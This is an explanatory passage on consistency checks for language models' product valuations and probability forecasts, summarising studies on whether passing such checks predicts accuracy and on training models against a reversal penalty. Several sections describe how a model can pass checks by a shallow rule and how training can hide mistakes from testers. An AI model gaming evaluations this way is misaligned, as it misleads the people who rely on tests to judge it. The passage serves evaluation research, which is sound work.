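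Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that passing a complete set of consistency tests shows only that a model behaves as if it has an objective, and that objective could be terrible. This follows from theorems in economics showing that a person's choices satisfy certain rules exactly when some objective, such as a utility function, could have produced them. As Andrews recounts, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods. It scored above 0.997 on an index where 1 is perfectly consistent, which was better than people in similar experiments, but this doesn't mean that it divided the money well.

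Detecting a doubled valuation requires a fact from outside the model's answers. For example, a shopper who can buy the identical laptop next door for $1,000 shouldn't pay $1,200 for it, and a firm that can resell a machine for exactly $1,300 shouldn't pay more than that. *Probability Contracts* (2026) does this for probabilities, using problems whose exact answers can be computed to find errors shared by answers that are consistent with each other.

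### Passing by a simple rule

A model that simply responds to larger numbers could put the laptops in order. For example, it could add up the numbers in each Lenovo description, so that an i5 laptop with 8 GB of memory and a 256 GB drive becomes 5 + 8 + 256 = 269. From the most basic design to the best, the totals are 269, 271, 273, 281, 297, 329 and 585. These are in the correct order, though they are absurd as dollar valuations. The same method would correctly order all 156 testable pairs among the 24 possible laptops.

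Three controls would reveal this rule. The last column addresses the other concern about laptops, that a model might only be reproducing the variation in listed prices.

| Change to the description | Sensible valuation | "Bigger number is better" | Recall of listed prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight rises from 1.2 to 1.8 kg | Falls | Rises | Probably falls |
| Order number changes from 1204 to 8817 | Stays the same | Rises | Stays the same |
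| Invented fault rating, where lower is better, rises from 3 to 7 | Falls | Rises | No prices to recall |

Changing the units can also reverse whether a higher number means a better product. A car that travels 50 miles per gallon is more efficient than one that travels 40, but in liters per 100 kilometers the more efficient car has the lower figure, 4.7 compared with 5.9.

Changing an irrelevant detail, such as an order number, also measures how far a valuation moves for no good reason, much as repeating a question measures random variation. The detail must be truly irrelevant, though. A model number may not be, because a higher one could reasonably suggest a newer laptop.

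An invented specification needs an explanation in the prompt, such as how often machines with each rating break down. Without an explanation, a model that assumes higher ratings are better is making the same guess most shoppers would. A model given the explanation has to use it, because no product page lists a price for the rating. The tester should run a second version in which higher ratings are better, so that a model can't pass by always lowering its price for unfamiliar terms.

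### Does consistency predict accuracy?

In their audit of metamorphic tests, Cho and colleagues had correct labels for the original questions, and about 27% of all tests passed even though the original answer was wrong. A pass hardly made the original answer more likely to be right. Based on their rounded figures for question answering, the original answer was wrong in about 24% of the tests that passed and 25% of those that failed. The figures were 18% and 19% for sentiment, and 28% and 32% for logical inference. Failures can still be meaningful, because they can come from the answer to the altered question.

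Forecasting gives a better test, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). A positive correlation means forecasters with worse violations were also less accurate. The ranges cover two sets of questions and two ways of measuring violations.

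| Check | Rule | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.21 to 0.52 |
| Negation | The chances of A and not-A add up to 1 | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording A leaves its chance unchanged | 0.13 to 0.61 |
| Conditional | Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| All ten combined | | 0.49 to 0.85 |

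The consequence check, which is the directional one, predicts accuracy much less well than the conditional check. One likely reason is that an inequality is easier to satisfy than an equation. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Such a forecaster also passes the consequence check but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. They also caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

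A check can no longer rank models once nearly all of them pass it. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) got excellent scores on a directional check of related forecasts, such as whether Bitcoin would end 2026 above $200,000 and whether it would end the year above $220,000.

Studies of whether a model repeats its answer have similarly mixed results. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), consistency across paraphrases had a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, which often repeated wrong answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that AI agents were right more often on tasks where they behaved consistently. But on hard tasks, 52 of 61 consistent results were scored as wrong, and about 70% of those were the agents' errors rather than problems with the scoring.

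The most encouraging result comes from SANE. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how many SANE tests they passed as graders of faithfulness, meaning whether a summary sticks to its source. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.852 with one based on human labels, compared with only 0.100 for a rival set of tests from a fixed library. The rival set had 55 valid cases to SANE's 165, so its pass rates were noisier, but the result suggests that well-chosen checks can identify better models.

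This evidence applies only partly to valuations. Probabilities have a fixed scale, so doubling them all would soon break the rule that the chances of A and not-A add up to 1. Valuations have no fixed total, so doubling them all would not break any ordering rule. A firm could reasonably use directional checks to discard the worst of several models. It would need sales or survey data to choose among the models that pass or to trust their dollar figures.

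### Training a model to pass

If reversals are mistakes, it seems natural to train them away. The obvious penalty, for a chain of products from worst to best, is the average of

max(V(xᵢ) − V(xᵢ₊₁), 0)

over neighboring products. It is zero for any model without reversals, including one that values everything at $1,000, so training on it alone could produce a model that ignores the specifications.

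Yuan and colleagues used this kind of penalty for forecasts, along with penalties for inaccuracy and for straying far from the original forecast. They trained a small model to read the reasoning behind groups of related forecasts by GPT-5.1 and then revise the forecasts. The table shows how this and other methods changed the Brier score (lower is better) and the size of the directional violations.

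| Method | Brier score | Directional violations |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that removes every violation | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained model, no consistency penalty | −9.7% | −37% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |

Removing every violation barely improved the forecasts in one case and made them worse in the other. Dropping the consistency penalty left accuracy about the same, while hiding the reasoning removed most of the accuracy gain. So the gain came mainly from weighing the evidence behind the forecasts, and the penalty mainly made the forecasts consistent.

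Paleka and colleagues got a similar result when they adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks. The forecasts did better on those checks, but didn't reliably improve on others or become more accurate. Training for accuracy seems to help consistency more than the reverse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on real outcomes reduced its consequence violations by 67% on one measure and 39% on another, though its consistency on negation got worse.

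For valuations, the equivalent of real outcomes would be people's purchases or survey answers, which sharply cut GPT-4o mini's error in the grocery experiment. Adding a penalty for reversals could still help, since a shopper is better off with an assistant that never prices a better laptop below a worse one. Andrews likewise proposes such penalties as a supplement to other training.

After such training, the checks used in it are poor evidence about the model. A tester would need new checks with different attributes, wordings and question formats, and could have a second model search for cases that still fail. Training can also hide mistakes. If a model that priced the two laptops at $850 and $700 learns to price both at $775, one or both prices may still be wrong, but the tester will no longer see the reversal that signaled a problem.
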